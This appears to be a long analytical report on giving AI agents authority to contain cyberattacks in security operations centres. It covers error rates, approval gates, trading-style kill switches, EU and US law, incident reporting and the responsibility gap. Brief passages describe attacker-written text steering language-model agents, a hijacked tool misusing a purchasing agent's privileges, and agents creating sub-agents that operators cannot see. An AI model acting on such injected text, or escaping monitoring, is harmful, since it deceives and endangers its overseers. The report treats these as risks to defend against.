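To judge whether the software decides well enough, a SOC needs to know what share of automated containment actions are mistaken. No vendor or agency seems to have published that figure for working SOCs. The one or two per cent that Slankamenac mentions is an error rate a business might agree to tolerate, not a measured one.

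Suppose an agent did achieve it, and 98% of its isolations were right. That would be more than enough for laptops. For the critical server, it would meet the 0.90 threshold that applies with a ten-minute review, but not the 0.99 threshold that applies if a supervisor can answer within a minute. The laboratory results are much lower. AIDA, the three-agent system that Tsegai and colleagues built to sort alerts, would be right in about 8% of its escalations if one alert in 1,000 were a real attack, which is just enough for a laptop with a ten-minute review.

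*Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to expect worse results outside the laboratory. Many experimental defence agents learn by trial and error in a simulated network, where they see its whole state. Real defenders get partial, noisy and often late information, and an agent trained on one network can't readily move to a network of a different size. These limits apply less to commercial agents built on language models, but text written by an attacker can steer those agents. Dotterrer and colleagues cite a 2025 paper in which researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind broke 12 published defences against such manipulation, with success rates above 90%.

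Errors in protective software can disable the computers it protects. On 21 April 2010 an update to McAfee's antivirus software mistook svchost.exe, a core part of Windows, for a virus and quarantined it. Computers running a common version of Windows XP lost their network connections and restarted repeatedly, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. On 13 January 2023 a faulty rule in Microsoft Defender deleted application shortcuts from users' computers. On 19 July 2024 a defective CrowdStrike update crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but machines that had already crashed often needed repair in person. This was a crash caused by an update to detection data, not a mistaken containment, but it shows that a fast correction helps little when the software has already acted everywhere.

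In each case one error reached every customer who had the update, within hours or less. An average error rate doesn't show whether errors happen together. An agent that is wrong in one of every hundred isolations, at random, causes a steady trickle of complaints to the SOC. If the same number of errors all happen in one morning, the average is identical but the company stops working.

People make such mistakes too. Cloudflare reports that on 6 February 2025 an employee handling a complaint about a single phishing page disabled the gateway to the company's entire R2 storage service, which was down for about an hour. A fair test would therefore compare an agent with the analyst who would otherwise decide, on the same cases and with the same time limit. The McAfee and Cloudflare failures don't provide that comparison, and Martin reports that Chismon considers autonomous defence not yet mature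 enough to rely on.

### Moving accountability to the design

Yazdinejad and colleagues give the fullest defence of the premise that accountability doesn't need a person at the moment of action. They say that a governance latency gap arises when safe operation requires action faster than human judgement, authorisation or accountability processes can work. Their example is an electricity grid that may have to isolate a compromised substation within milliseconds to stop failures from cascading, while regulatory procedures take minutes or longer. If isolating the substation required human consent, it would fail.

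Yazdinejad and colleagues propose moving accountability to the people who design and deploy the system, who must document an "autonomy envelope". This lists the permitted actions, the assets that the system may never alter automatically, the time limits and the fallback if sensors fail. In a power grid, the envelope might allow the system to filter traffic and isolate parts of the network, but forbid it to change the settings of protective relays. After an incident, outsiders must be able to reconstruct the path from event to action. Yazdinejad and colleagues count an incomplete or unauditable envelope as a governance failure even if nothing has gone wrong.

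This fits Bovens's definition, under which an approval gate is a form of control rather than accountability. A forum can question the manager who signed the envelope, examine the records and impose consequences even if no one clicked "approve" at 02:03. The proposal is still conceptual, since Yazdinejad and colleagues test it only on an invented grid incident and give no values for its thresholds.

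In Rowe's *AI in the SOC*, Dan Petrillo of the security company BlueVoyant takes the opposing side, arguing that full autonomy would have organisations give up human judgement and accountability in exchange for AI that is still maturing. Detection data are noisy, context is scattered across tools, and a broken log feed that the automation cannot repair can leave months of records missing. BlueVoyant sells the work of human analysts, so it has an interest here too. In Global Security Mag's *AI set to help cyber attackers more than defenders*, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs proposes a middle position, with advance approval for low-risk, reversible actions and a person's consent for changes with broad or uncertain impact.

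The better reason to keep a human approval gate on consequential actions is that people know things during an incident that no designer could have known beforehand. A gate adds this knowledge only if the request reaches someone who has it. In the migration case that was the server's owner, but a typical gate would have sent the request to an analyst.

A gate also changes the kind of account a forum can get. The manager who wrote the envelope can explain why the rule allowed isolation at a confidence of 0.9, but not why it was right to isolate a particular server on a particular night, because nobody considered that decision. Explaining the rule is enough when the isolated machine is a laptop. But a hospital whose ward lost its medication records might reasonably expect someone to have weighed the particular decision, if there was time.

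### What stock trading did

Stock traders stopped approving every order individually long ago, because no person can keep up with software that sends orders in fractions of a second. Regulators replaced individual approval with automatic limits and emergency stops. The US market access rule, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010, requires brokers to have checks that block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or look erroneous. The broker must control these checks itself, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

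On 1 August 2012, with the rule already in force, the broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. According to the SEC's 2013 order, a technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers, and the new code reused a switch that activated a long-abandoned function on that server. While handling 212 customer orders, the system sent millions of orders to the market. Before trading opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails that pointed to the error, but the company hadn't designed those messages as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. During the incident, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which made the problem worse.

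The Knight case shows that a forum can hold a company to account for a machine-speed failure. The SEC reconstructed the events in detail, found that Knight had broken the market access rule, and fined it $12 million. But that accountability did little to limit the loss itself. Knight was losing about $10 million a minute, even though it already had formal duties meant to prevent this.

The EU's technical standards for algorithmic trading, which have applied since 2018, are more specific about stopping a system. A firm must be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders immediately, and its monitoring must raise alerts within five seconds. After a set number of repeated executions, the system must switch itself off until a designated member of staff turns it back on.

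A SOC could copy that last rule. After, say, 20 isolations in an hour, the agent would have to stop isolating and call a person. This would have capped the mass lockout in Kang and colleagues' scenario, and it would limit what an attacker could achieve with staged alarms. An intruder could use up the quota with decoys before starting the real attack, so the agent should still request approval for further isolations after it reaches the limit.

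Two differences between a broker and a security operations center (SOC) limit the comparison. A broker can set one limit for all its orders because it can measure them all in money, but a SOC has no common unit for comparing a disabled laptop with a disabled hospital server. A SOC also can't safely stop defending, whereas a broker can stop trading fairly safely, apart from the positions it already holds.

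### Between asking first and acting alone

A SOC has options between requiring human approval for every action and requiring none. It can let the agent act and have a person review the action immediately afterwards, so a mistake lasts only as long as the review takes. It can also make each isolation expire after a short time unless a person confirms it. Yazdinejad and colleagues include such time limits in their envelope.

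The table gives the expected cost of each design. It assumes that isolating a server by mistake costs €20,000 in dropped sessions plus €10,000 for every minute offline. It also assumes that the supervisor answers after ten minutes in 85% of cases, and that otherwise nobody looks for three hours. The assumptions about the cost and spread of attacks are the same as before.

| Chance the attack is real | Ask first | Isolate until someone reviews | Isolate for 30 minutes, then lapse unless confirmed |
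|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | €80,000 | €338,000 | €165,000 |
| 30% | €239,000 | €263,000 | €194,000 |
| 50% | €398,000 | €188,000 | €224,000 |
| 90% | €716,000 | €38,000 | €283,000 |

With these inputs, asking first is cheapest when the chance of a real attack is below about 23%, and isolating until review is cheapest above about 43%. Between those values, the lapsing isolation is cheapest. Its advantage over isolating until review comes entirely from the nights when nobody answers. If the supervisor always replied in ten minutes, the two would cost the same.

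Attackers also prefer those nights, since Sophos finds that most ransomware attacks happen outside working hours. An intruder who knows about the 30-minute limit can wait it out. The SOC can make this harder by replacing the isolation with a milder restriction when the limit expires, such as slowed connections and no access to administrators' logins, instead of restoring everything at once. It could also pay for someone to be awake. In this example, at a 30% chance of attack, asking first would cost about €175,000 instead of €239,000 if the supervisor always answered in ten minutes.

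The remaining design requires approval only when a threshold is crossed. In the version by Yazdinejad and colleagues, the system asks a person or drops to reduced authority if too much time has passed (presumably since it began acting alone), its confidence is too low, the estimated risk is too high, or the effects on other organisations are too large. They would judge the thresholds by how often the system escalates needlessly and how often it fails to escalate when it should.

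A limit based on the agent's confidence is less trustworthy than one based on the cost of losing a server, because an attacker may have shaped the evidence behind that confidence. The cost depends on what the business uses the server for, which the SOC can establish beforehand and an intruder can't fake by renaming files. A rule that lets the agent act whenever it is confident enough is therefore weaker than one that bars it from acting on certain assets whatever its confidence. The model would let the agent isolate the €5 million server at 0.95 confidence, but only if that figure is as reliable as it would be without an attacker.

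When an attack on that server is real and fast, waiting ten minutes for a review before isolating it costs about €583,000 in the model, compared with €5 million for each mistaken isolation. The substation is a harder case because no review is short enough and a mistake may black out a town. Someone has to decide before the attack whether the system isolates the substation or leaves it connected, and should expect to explain that choice to a forum, including the losses they accepted.

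## What laws, standards and official guidance require

After an outage, an organisation may have to answer to a regulator, an auditor and a customer, who apply rules of different force. Law applies whether or not the organisation agrees to it, while contracts and certification schemes bind those who sign up to them. For example, a shop that accepts payment cards must keep audit logs for twelve months under PCI DSS, the card industry's security standard. Government guidance is not binding in itself, although a court may consult it when deciding what a careful organisation would have done. Some guidance is compulsory for certain organisations. US federal agencies must follow SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, but it is optional for most companies.

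### The EU AI Act and its dates

Most duties in the EU's AI Act concern systems it classes as high-risk. Four of its articles deal with records and human control.

| Article | Who must comply | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider (usually the vendor) | Build the system so that it records events automatically |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, resist automation bias, override its output and stop it safely |
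| 26 | Deployer | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, keep logs and report risks and incidents |

The European Commission's *Article 26* adds that deployers using a high-risk system in the workplace must tell affected workers and their representatives. Deployers must keep logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control", in the wording reproduced by SpringLex, an online copy of the law. A SOC that uses a cloud product and wants the vendor's logs therefore needs a contract that entitles it to them.

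These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved their start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, such as recruitment and critical infrastructure. For AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as lifts and medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that these dates do not depend on when the technical standards appear, so companies should not plan on another extension.

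A system already on the market when its compliance date arrives is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. It will be hard to judge whether an AI agent's design has changed significantly, because a vendor could change the agent's decisions a good deal by replacing its language model while keeping the same name, screens and permissions.

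### Why most security tools fall outside

Annex III covers AI used as a safety component in critical infrastructure, such as the electricity supply. Under Recital 55 of the Act, components used solely for cybersecurity are not safety components, so a tool that only defends a power company's network against cyberattacks would not count as one. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) gives examples of excluded tools, including a honeypot, or decoy system, that neutralises threats in real time. Another example is a tool that monitors a grid's communication networks, alerts security staff to suspicious activity, and operates independently of the equipment that controls the physical grid.

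The draft also treats an infrastructure tool as high-risk only if a member state has designated the organisation using it as critical under a separate EU directive. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* concludes that the same system falls outside the category when a non-designated organisation uses it.

The draft guidelines don't make clear whether a cybersecurity tool that itself isolates grid equipment, such as the compromised substation in Yazdinejad and colleagues' example, is a safety component. The honeypot example suggests that such a tool can act against an attacker and still be excluded. The draft also says that a component designed solely to prevent damage caused by third parties is not a safety component, and an intruder is presumably a third party.

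However, the grid monitor in the Commission's example only alerts people and has no connection to the controls, while this tool acts on them. The draft counts a system that triggers a safe stop in dangerous conditions as a safety component. If the utility isolates the substation to keep transformers from burning out, the tool protects physical equipment as well as a network, so it is difficult to call its purpose "solely" cybersecurity.

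In two of the Commission's other examples, a system that detects anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it supports decisions about critical functions, such as shutdowns, but not if it detects them for a human operator to check. The same product could fit both descriptions, which makes it harder to distinguish high-risk systems from others.

The definition of a safety component also changed after the Commission published the draft in May. Under the July regulation, a component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure endangers them. An isolation tool that wrongly disconnects a substation could meet the second test whatever its purpose. Recital 55 still excludes components that are purely for cybersecurity, so a utility could argue either way. The safer reading is that a tool at a designated utility is high-risk if it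 can control physical equipment, but not if it can only cut an office network link.

Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on how the vendor, as provider, describes its intended purpose. Under Article 25, a deployer that gives a system a new, high-risk purpose takes on the provider's duties. A utility could take on those duties by connecting an office containment tool to its circuit breakers.

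According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, the consultation on the guidelines ran until 23 July 2026, and even the final version will not be binding. Jones Day still expects national authorities to use them as a benchmark (*Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk*, 2026).

The cybersecurity exclusion concerns critical infrastructure, so a security tool can still be high-risk under Annex III's separate listing for systems that monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour. A tool that scores employees as possible insider threats could be covered if the employer uses the scores to judge them. Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) notes that decisions about workers must reach a "threshold of significance", which the allocation of office space does not. Cuatrecasas' *Draft guidelines AI systems* explains that a listed system that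 profiles people cannot use the Act's exceptions for minor tasks. For AI in regulated products, Open Legal Blog Archive's *High-Risk AI System Guidance Published* (2026) reports that the Commission specifically identifies cybersecurity systems as potentially in scope.

AI providers and deployers in the EU, including every SOC that uses AI, must already take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, whatever the system's risk class. The measures must take account of each person's training and the setting in which the AI is used. The July regulation softened this duty, which no longer requires any specific level of knowledge. If an analyst doesn't know that the agent can't see the change calendar, that would still reflect poorly on the measures taken.

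### Rules on decisions about people

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, applies to most SOCs in Europe because logins and activity logs relate to identifiable people. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or explicitly consented to by the person. If the exception rests on a contract or consent, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

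There is no general exemption for security. Under Recital 71, a law may authorise decisions that ensure "the security and reliability of a service", so a SOC that relies on this exception has to find such a law.

Most containment probably doesn't affect people significantly enough for Article 22 to apply. An employee who loses access for an hour and can phone the help desk is inconvenienced. The same lock over a weekend could significantly affect a driver who earns a living through the account, or a customer with no other way to pay for food. A short expiry time therefore reduces the legal risk as well as the damage. If the effect is significant, nominal human review doesn't take the decision outside Article 22, as an Amsterdam court held in a case against Uber.

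In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it produces a score that a lender relies on heavily. By the same reasoning, an "insider risk" score might itself be an automated decision if the personnel department dismisses everyone who scores above 90.

Article 32 requires security appropriate to the risk, including regular testing of the measures and the ability to keep systems available and restore access to personal data promptly after an incident. An organisation can breach this by leaving an intruder connected or by isolating medical records with no tested way to restore them. A regulator can refer to official guidance when deciding what is "appropriate".

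California's privacy agency completed its rules on automated decision-making in September 2025, and businesses that already use such technology must comply by 1 January 2027. The rules apply when software processes personal information and replaces, or substantially replaces, human judgement in a significant decision about finance, housing, education, employment or health care. Suspending or dismissing a worker counts as a significant decision, but a brief account lock on its own probably doesn't.

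Human review takes a decision outside these rules only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the result. An analyst who approves an output after four seconds is unlikely to have analysed it in this way.

The definition excludes firewalls, antivirus and anti-malware software only if they don't replace human decision-making. An earlier draft would have exempted businesses from offering an opt-out when they used the technology only for security or fraud prevention. The final rules dropped that exemption but let a business omit details from its notices if they would compromise its security. A business can avoid offering an opt-out by letting people appeal to a human who can overturn the decision.

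### Reporting deadlines

Several laws require an organisation to report a serious incident within hours or days, often before it knows what happened. The table shows the main deadlines and the information that records of automated decisions need to provide.

| Rule | Who reports | Deadlines | What the decision record must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 (EU) | Organisations in sectors such as energy, health and cloud services | Early warning 24 hours after awareness, notification at 72 hours, final report one month after the notification | First, when the organisation knew and whether it suspects an attack; then the impact and traces of the intruder; finally the root cause |
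| DORA (EU) | Financial firms | First report four hours after classifying the incident as major and within 24 hours of awareness; second 72 hours after the first; final one month after the second | Times of detection and classification and the services affected; then containment and recovery; finally causes and costs |
| GDPR (EU) | Organisations responsible for personal data | 72 hours after awareness, unless a risk to people is unlikely | Whose data, roughly how many people, the likely consequences and the response |
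| SEC rule (US) | Companies listed in the US | Four business days after deciding that the incident is material | Nature, scope, timing and impact, and evidence that the company did not delay the decision |
| CIRCIA (US) | Covered critical infrastructure organisations | 72 hours after reasonably believing that a covered incident occurred; 24 hours after paying a ransom | The systems affected, the sequence of events and the response |

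DORA and the GDPR apply directly across the EU, while NIS2 is a directive that each country puts into national law. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the GDPR deadline to 96 hours and limiting it to breaches likely to put people at high risk, but Regulation 2026/1744 did not make these changes. The reporting duty in CIRCIA, a 2022 US statute, starts only when a final rule takes effect. The US cybersecurity agency CISA proposed that rule in April 2024, missed the statutory deadline of October 2025 for finalizing it, and then aimed for May 2026. The table's CIRCIA figures come from the statute, so a US utility needs to check the rule's current text and start date before relying on them.

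Most of these deadlines start when the organisation becomes aware of the incident, and automation makes that moment harder to identify. Suppose an agent logs a finding at 02:03 that an intruder has copied customer records, and nobody reads it until 08:30. European data protection authorities consider an organisation aware when it has a reasonable degree of certainty that a breach has compromised personal data. They also expect it to have measures for detecting breaches quickly. The company could argue that it became aware at 08:30, but a regulator could reply that the company chose to let the agent investigate unsupervised overnight. The record should contain both times, and it is safer to count from 02:03.

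An agent that wrongly closes an alert can also delay the company's awareness of an intrusion, possibly by weeks. A record of the dismissal would help show whether the company missed the attack despite reasonable effort or had set the agent up to close cases on weak evidence.

A mistaken containment can be a reportable incident even if no attacker was involved. NIS2 defines an incident to include any event that compromises the availability of data or services. Under DORA's detailed criteria, an incident is major if it affects critical services and crosses at least two thresholds, which include two hours of downtime for a critical function and €100,000 in costs. If an agent wrongly isolates a bank's payment server for five hours at a cost of €300,000, the bank must report the outage even though its own defence caused it. The outage in the migration case lasted about 18 minutes, so it would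 not have crossed the downtime threshold.

The early deadlines also mean that an organisation will report some things that turn out to be wrong, especially if the intruder has manipulated the evidence. In the NIS2 early warning, the organisation has to say only whether it suspects a malicious act, so it can answer honestly on weak evidence. If it records what its sensors observed separately from what the agent inferred, it can correct the inference in the next report without seeming to change the facts.

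### Acting outside one's own network

An organisation's authority to contain an attack generally covers only its own systems. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation, with no exception for victims who counterattack. Congress considered a bill in 2017 and again in 2019 that would have allowed limited pursuit of intruders, but did not pass it. The UK's Computer Misuse Act also prohibits unauthorised access. One reason for the caution is that attackers often work through computers they have taken over, so a counterattack may damage a hospital or a small business.

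The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets a company take defensive measures on its own systems, and on the systems of others who consent in writing. It does not cover measures that destroy or substantially harm a third party's system. Congress let the law lapse in autumn 2025 and then renewed it for short periods, so a company has to check that it is in force before relying on it.

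An agent can cross a legal boundary without anyone intending it. Suppose it finds a stolen file on a rented server abroad, along with a password the intruder left behind. Using the password to delete the file would be effective containment, but it would probably be a crime. The SOC should therefore define the assets in scope by ownership or written consent, because "any system holding our data" would include that server.

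The US military's policy on autonomous weapons, Defense Department Directive 3000.09, doesn't set a standard for autonomous cyber actions. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force, but its January 2023 edition excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities. The original 2012 directive also excluded cyberspace systems. A military security operations centre that lets an agent disconnect a network, or attack someone else's, is subject to other rules, including the law of armed conflict where it applies.

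### What the six agencies advise

In May 2026, six agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US published the most detailed official advice on AI agents so far. Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) led the work, and the US's CISA and the UK's NCSC took part. The guidance covers agents in general and is not legal advice. Its most restrictive recommendation is to use agentic AI only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give it broad or unrestricted access.

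The accountability risks it describes come mostly from dividing work among several agents. In one scenario, planning, retrieval and execution agents together approve an incorrect payment. Each agent has a narrow task and keeps its own log, so nobody can tell which component or design choice caused the error. Agents may also create sub-agents that operators don't see, and use tools that run outside the organisation's monitoring. In another scenario, an attacker takes over a minor tool connected to a purchasing agent and uses the agent's privileges to alter contracts. The audit log looks legitimate because a trusted agent carried out every action.

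Based on these cases, the agencies advise organisations to keep one unified log of all exchanges between agents, including a readable record of tool use and the sources each agent consulted. Several independent monitoring systems should compare the agents' reports with the system logs. Organisations should also check whether agents did what they said they would do, and define legal accountability and ownership of risk in written policies.

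The agencies propose stricter approval for higher-stakes actions. Several agents should agree on a moderate-stakes action, and a high-stakes action should also need a person's approval. The agencies list resetting systems and deleting critical records among the actions that call for a human checkpoint. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when approval is necessary.

Agreement among agents adds little assurance if they all read the same log. The guidance separates roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator" so that the agent that gathers evidence can't also act on it, but this doesn't correct false evidence that the Reader passes on without detecting it. For moderate-stakes decisions, a SOC would do better to require evidence from a second source than agreement from a second agent.

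The agencies recommend a fail-safe default in which an uncertain agent stops and refers the matter to a human reviewer. That is nearly always safe for an agent that pays invoices, but a defensive agent that stops may let an attack continue. The agencies also recommend graceful degradation, in which a system keeps some functions when others fail. A SOC could apply this by allowing an uncertain agent to take a few mild measures that expire.

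The low-risk recommendation conflicts with much of what SOCs report doing, since more than half the teams in the Strike48 survey let their agents act without prior approval, at least within defined boundaries. Read literally, the recommendation might exclude even investigation, since an agent that searches employees' email is handling sensitive data. The NCSC co-wrote the guidance, and its later framework starts by automating the least risky defensive actions. This suggests a milder reading, in which "low-risk" describes each action. The survey doesn't cover what the teams' agents may do, so it can't show how many of those teams follow even the milder reading.

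A SOC does not break the law by going further than the agencies advise. But if its agent takes down a hospital system, it should expect someone to ask why it set the advice aside. A better answer than "our competitors do it" would give the measured harm caused by delay for that type of asset, the tests the agent passed and the name of whoever accepted the risk.

### Internal rules and the standards behind them

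Organisations already have internal rules for people who change important systems, and an agent that isolates a server is changing one. Three of these rules matter most:

- **Change control** requires someone to assess and approve a change before anyone makes it. Many IT departments pre-approve routine changes and review emergency ones afterwards. A SOC can register short laptop isolations as routine changes, and treat a server isolation as an emergency change with a review the next day.
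- **Separation of duties** prevents one person from controlling a sensitive process from start to finish. The person who writes the agent's scope should not be the only one who approves it, and the agent should not be able to edit its own policy.
- **Access review** means checking regularly whether each account still needs its privileges. The agent's accounts belong in this review, with a named owner who has to justify them.

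Access reviews need some adjustment for agents. Reviewers usually remove privileges that nobody has used for months, but an agent's emergency power to isolate a server may go unused for a year because there was no emergency. The reviewer should ask when the SOC last tested that power and who still wants the agent to have it. Reviewers should also avoid approving every privilege just because the agent is a security tool.

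The main security standards include these rules. SP 800-53 and ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security, both have controls for all three. Accredited auditors can certify organisations against ISO/IEC 27001, and customers often require the certificate by contract. PCI DSS requires reviews of user accounts at least every six months.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) is voluntary and divides risk management into four functions, called govern, map, measure and manage. In August 2025 NIST proposed sets of SP 800-53 security controls tailored to AI, including sets for single agents and for groups of agents. ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) is a certifiable standard for managing AI that requires organisations to assign responsibilities and assess the impact of their AI systems.

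An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that an auditor found a working management process, not that the agent's thresholds are sensible or that any particular isolation was justified. The standard lets organisations set many of their own risk criteria, so two certified SOCs could give the same agent very different powers. A forum can learn more from the documents behind the certificate, such as the risk assessment signed before the agent went live.

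### One incident under several rules

Suppose a payment company listed in New York has a licensed subsidiary in Dublin. At 02:03 on a Tuesday, the subsidiary's AI agent detects an intruder using an employee's stolen login. The agent isolates the main payment server and suspends the login.

| Time | Event | Legal consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 02:03 | Agent isolates the server and suspends the login | Earliest plausible moment of awareness |
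| Tuesday 02:09 | Supervisor opens the alert | DORA's 24-hour limit runs from now at the latest |
| Tuesday 06:00 | Subsidiary classifies the incident as major | First DORA report due by 10:00 |
| Tuesday 07:15 | Server is back after more than five hours | Downtime threshold already crossed |
| Tuesday 09:30 | Subsidiary sends the first DORA report | Second report due by Friday 09:30 |
| Tuesday 15:00 | Analysts confirm that the intruder copied 40,000 customers' records | GDPR notification due by Friday 15:00 |
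| Thursday 17:00 | Parent decides that the incident is material | SEC filing due the following Wednesday |

DORA's reporting rules replace NIS2's for financial firms, so NIS2 requires no separate report. If CIRCIA's final rule is in force and covers the parent, the parent may also face a 72-hour reporting deadline in the US. The subsidiary may also have to tell the 40,000 customers directly, which the GDPR requires when a breach is likely to put people at high risk. The AI Act's high-risk duties probably don't apply to the agent, even after December 2027, because it defends a payment network and controls no physical equipment.

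Suspending an employee's stolen login for a few hours is unlikely to be a significant decision under Article 22. But if the agent's report names the employee as a probable accomplice, and the personnel department suspends the employee without pay on that basis alone, the company has made a significant decision based on an automated judgement, with a reviewer who may have added nothing. For an employee in California, the state's rules could apply to the unpaid suspension from January 2027. The company should have someone examine the evidence that the login was stolen, and hear from the employee, before it takes any action over pay.

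A company might state in its first DORA report, at 09:30 on Tuesday, that it has found no loss of data, and by Friday tell the data protection authority that an intruder took 40,000 records. Both statements can be honest, but to show this the company needs a record of what its AI agent and analysts had found by 09:30 on Tuesday, with the later discovery added as a new entry.

The company also has to decide how long to keep that record. CISA's proposed CIRCIA rule would require it to keep data about a reported incident for at least two years, while the GDPR requires it to delete personal data it no longer needs. The company can keep the evidence for this incident for two years and let the rest of that night's logs expire on the normal schedule.

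## Who answers when an automated action causes harm

In the migration case, customers lost a service for about 18 minutes, and nobody at the SOC had decided to isolate the server. Someone still has to explain the outage and pay for it. Some philosophers argue that when a machine learns and acts by itself, there may be nobody who can fairly be blamed, a problem they call the responsibility gap.

### The argument for a gap

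The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A person is responsible for a harm only if that person could foresee and control it.
2. When a learning machine acts by itself, nobody can foresee or control what it does.
3. So nobody is responsible for the harm.

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts with ordinary products. A manual describes what a machine will do, so the operator can control it and is responsible for the result. Even a candle has an implicit manual. Someone who burns down a house with a normal candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

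A machine that learns while in use has no such manual. Matthias imagines an elevator that adapts to a building's traffic and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, causing a costly missed meeting. The manufacturer might be able to prove that average waiting times will eventually be as short as possible, but could not have predicted this wait. The wait isn't a construction fault either, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. Matthias thinks society can't do without such machines, and concludes that we need moral and legal ways to deal with the gap.

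Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, draws a stricter conclusion from an imagined war crime in which an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. Sparrow argues that no one can fairly be held responsible. The programmers may have warned of the aircraft's limits, and they can't control choices it makes based on its own experience. The commanding officer didn't choose the target, and punishing the machine makes no sense unless it can suffer. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are too autonomous for their commanders to control but not autonomous enough to be responsible themselves. Since a just war requires that someone be responsible for each death, Sparrow concludes that using these weapons would be wrong.

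To hold someone responsible for a harm, we usually require only that they could have foreseen that kind of harm. Nobody foresaw that the agent would isolate APP-7 at 02:03, but anyone who let it act on mass renaming without a current change calendar could have foreseen that it would eventually isolate a server during a migration. Similarly, a driver who speeds through a town is responsible for hitting a pedestrian even without having known which one it would be.

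Matthias replies that a statistic, such as 97% of elevators running close to their best performance, does not guarantee against errors. But a manager who knowingly accepts an error rate is responsible for accepting it, even without a guarantee. Matthias also allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive elevators without proper warnings. The remaining responsibility gap covers harms of a kind that nobody could have anticipated. In security, an intruder often causes such harms on purpose and is then to blame, though courts can rarely reach them.

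### Replies to the argument

Wood (2024), in *Reply to Collective Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence*, holds that behind almost every autonomous weapon is a person who is obviously responsible for deploying it and for everything that follows. Sparrow partly agrees. If "autonomous" means only "unpredictable", he says, using the weapon is like firing long-range artillery, and the officer is responsible for shells that land off target. He thinks a machine that really chooses its targets is different, but concedes that the nature of this choice "must remain somewhat mysterious". Today's security agents seem closer to the artillery, because they sometimes isolate the wrong server, and we can recognize this without settling whether they have free will.

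A manager who deploys an agent should not have to answer for everything that follows. If the vendor replaces the agent's model without telling the SOC, the manager didn't choose to accept the risk of the new model's mistakes. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that someone of high enough standing could accept responsibility in advance, which they call a "blank check". This guarantees that a forum has someone to question, but unless that person can also restrict the agent or switch it off, the arrangement is unfair and makes them a scapegoat.

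Responsibility can also be shared. In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke answers Sparrow by arguing that people at several levels of the military chain of command shape what a weapon does. A SOC has a similar chain, from the executive who approved its charter to the engineer who connects the calendar. Each person's share may become too small for anyone to act on, which is Bovens's problem of many hands. Sharing responsibility therefore works only if someone assigned the duties beforehand.

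Under strict liability, the injured person has to show that the product or activity caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. Matthias notes that when nobody is at fault, as when a remotely driven Mars vehicle falls into a hole, society spreads the loss through taxes and insurance. Strict liability instead puts the loss on the business that profits from the machine. That business can buy insurance, and bearing the loss gives it a reason to prevent further accidents.

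*AUDITA* (2026), a proposal for certified records of what AI agents did, adopts a division of the responsibility gap into four: culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. In the migration case, these would mean that nobody deserves blame, that staff can't explain their own part, that the public can't get an explanation, and that nobody felt bound to prevent the outage. Compensating customers fixes none of these, but good records help with explanations, and duties assigned in advance help with prevention. An organisation can owe a forum an account even when no individual is culpable.

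### The moral crumple zone

When an automated system fails, people often blame the nearest human operator for something the operator had little control over. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this operator to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Blaming the operator protects the technology's reputation.

At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, workers had left valves closed after a test, and nothing in the control room showed it. The operators also had no direct reading of the cooling water level in a key tank. They misread the situation and shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor. Newspapers blamed human error, though managers had known for weeks about problems with the filter that started the accident.

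In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447. The autopilot handed control to pilots who had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automation, and all 228 people on board died. Elish explains that under the certification rules, an autopilot has worked correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, which leaves the pilot as the only part that could have failed.

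Elish accepts that the operators in both cases made serious mistakes. The cases illustrate a pattern but can't show how common it is. Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25 radiation machine, which gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The public blamed its software. The technicians had no way to see the malfunction, and investigators had worked for months before the press reported it.

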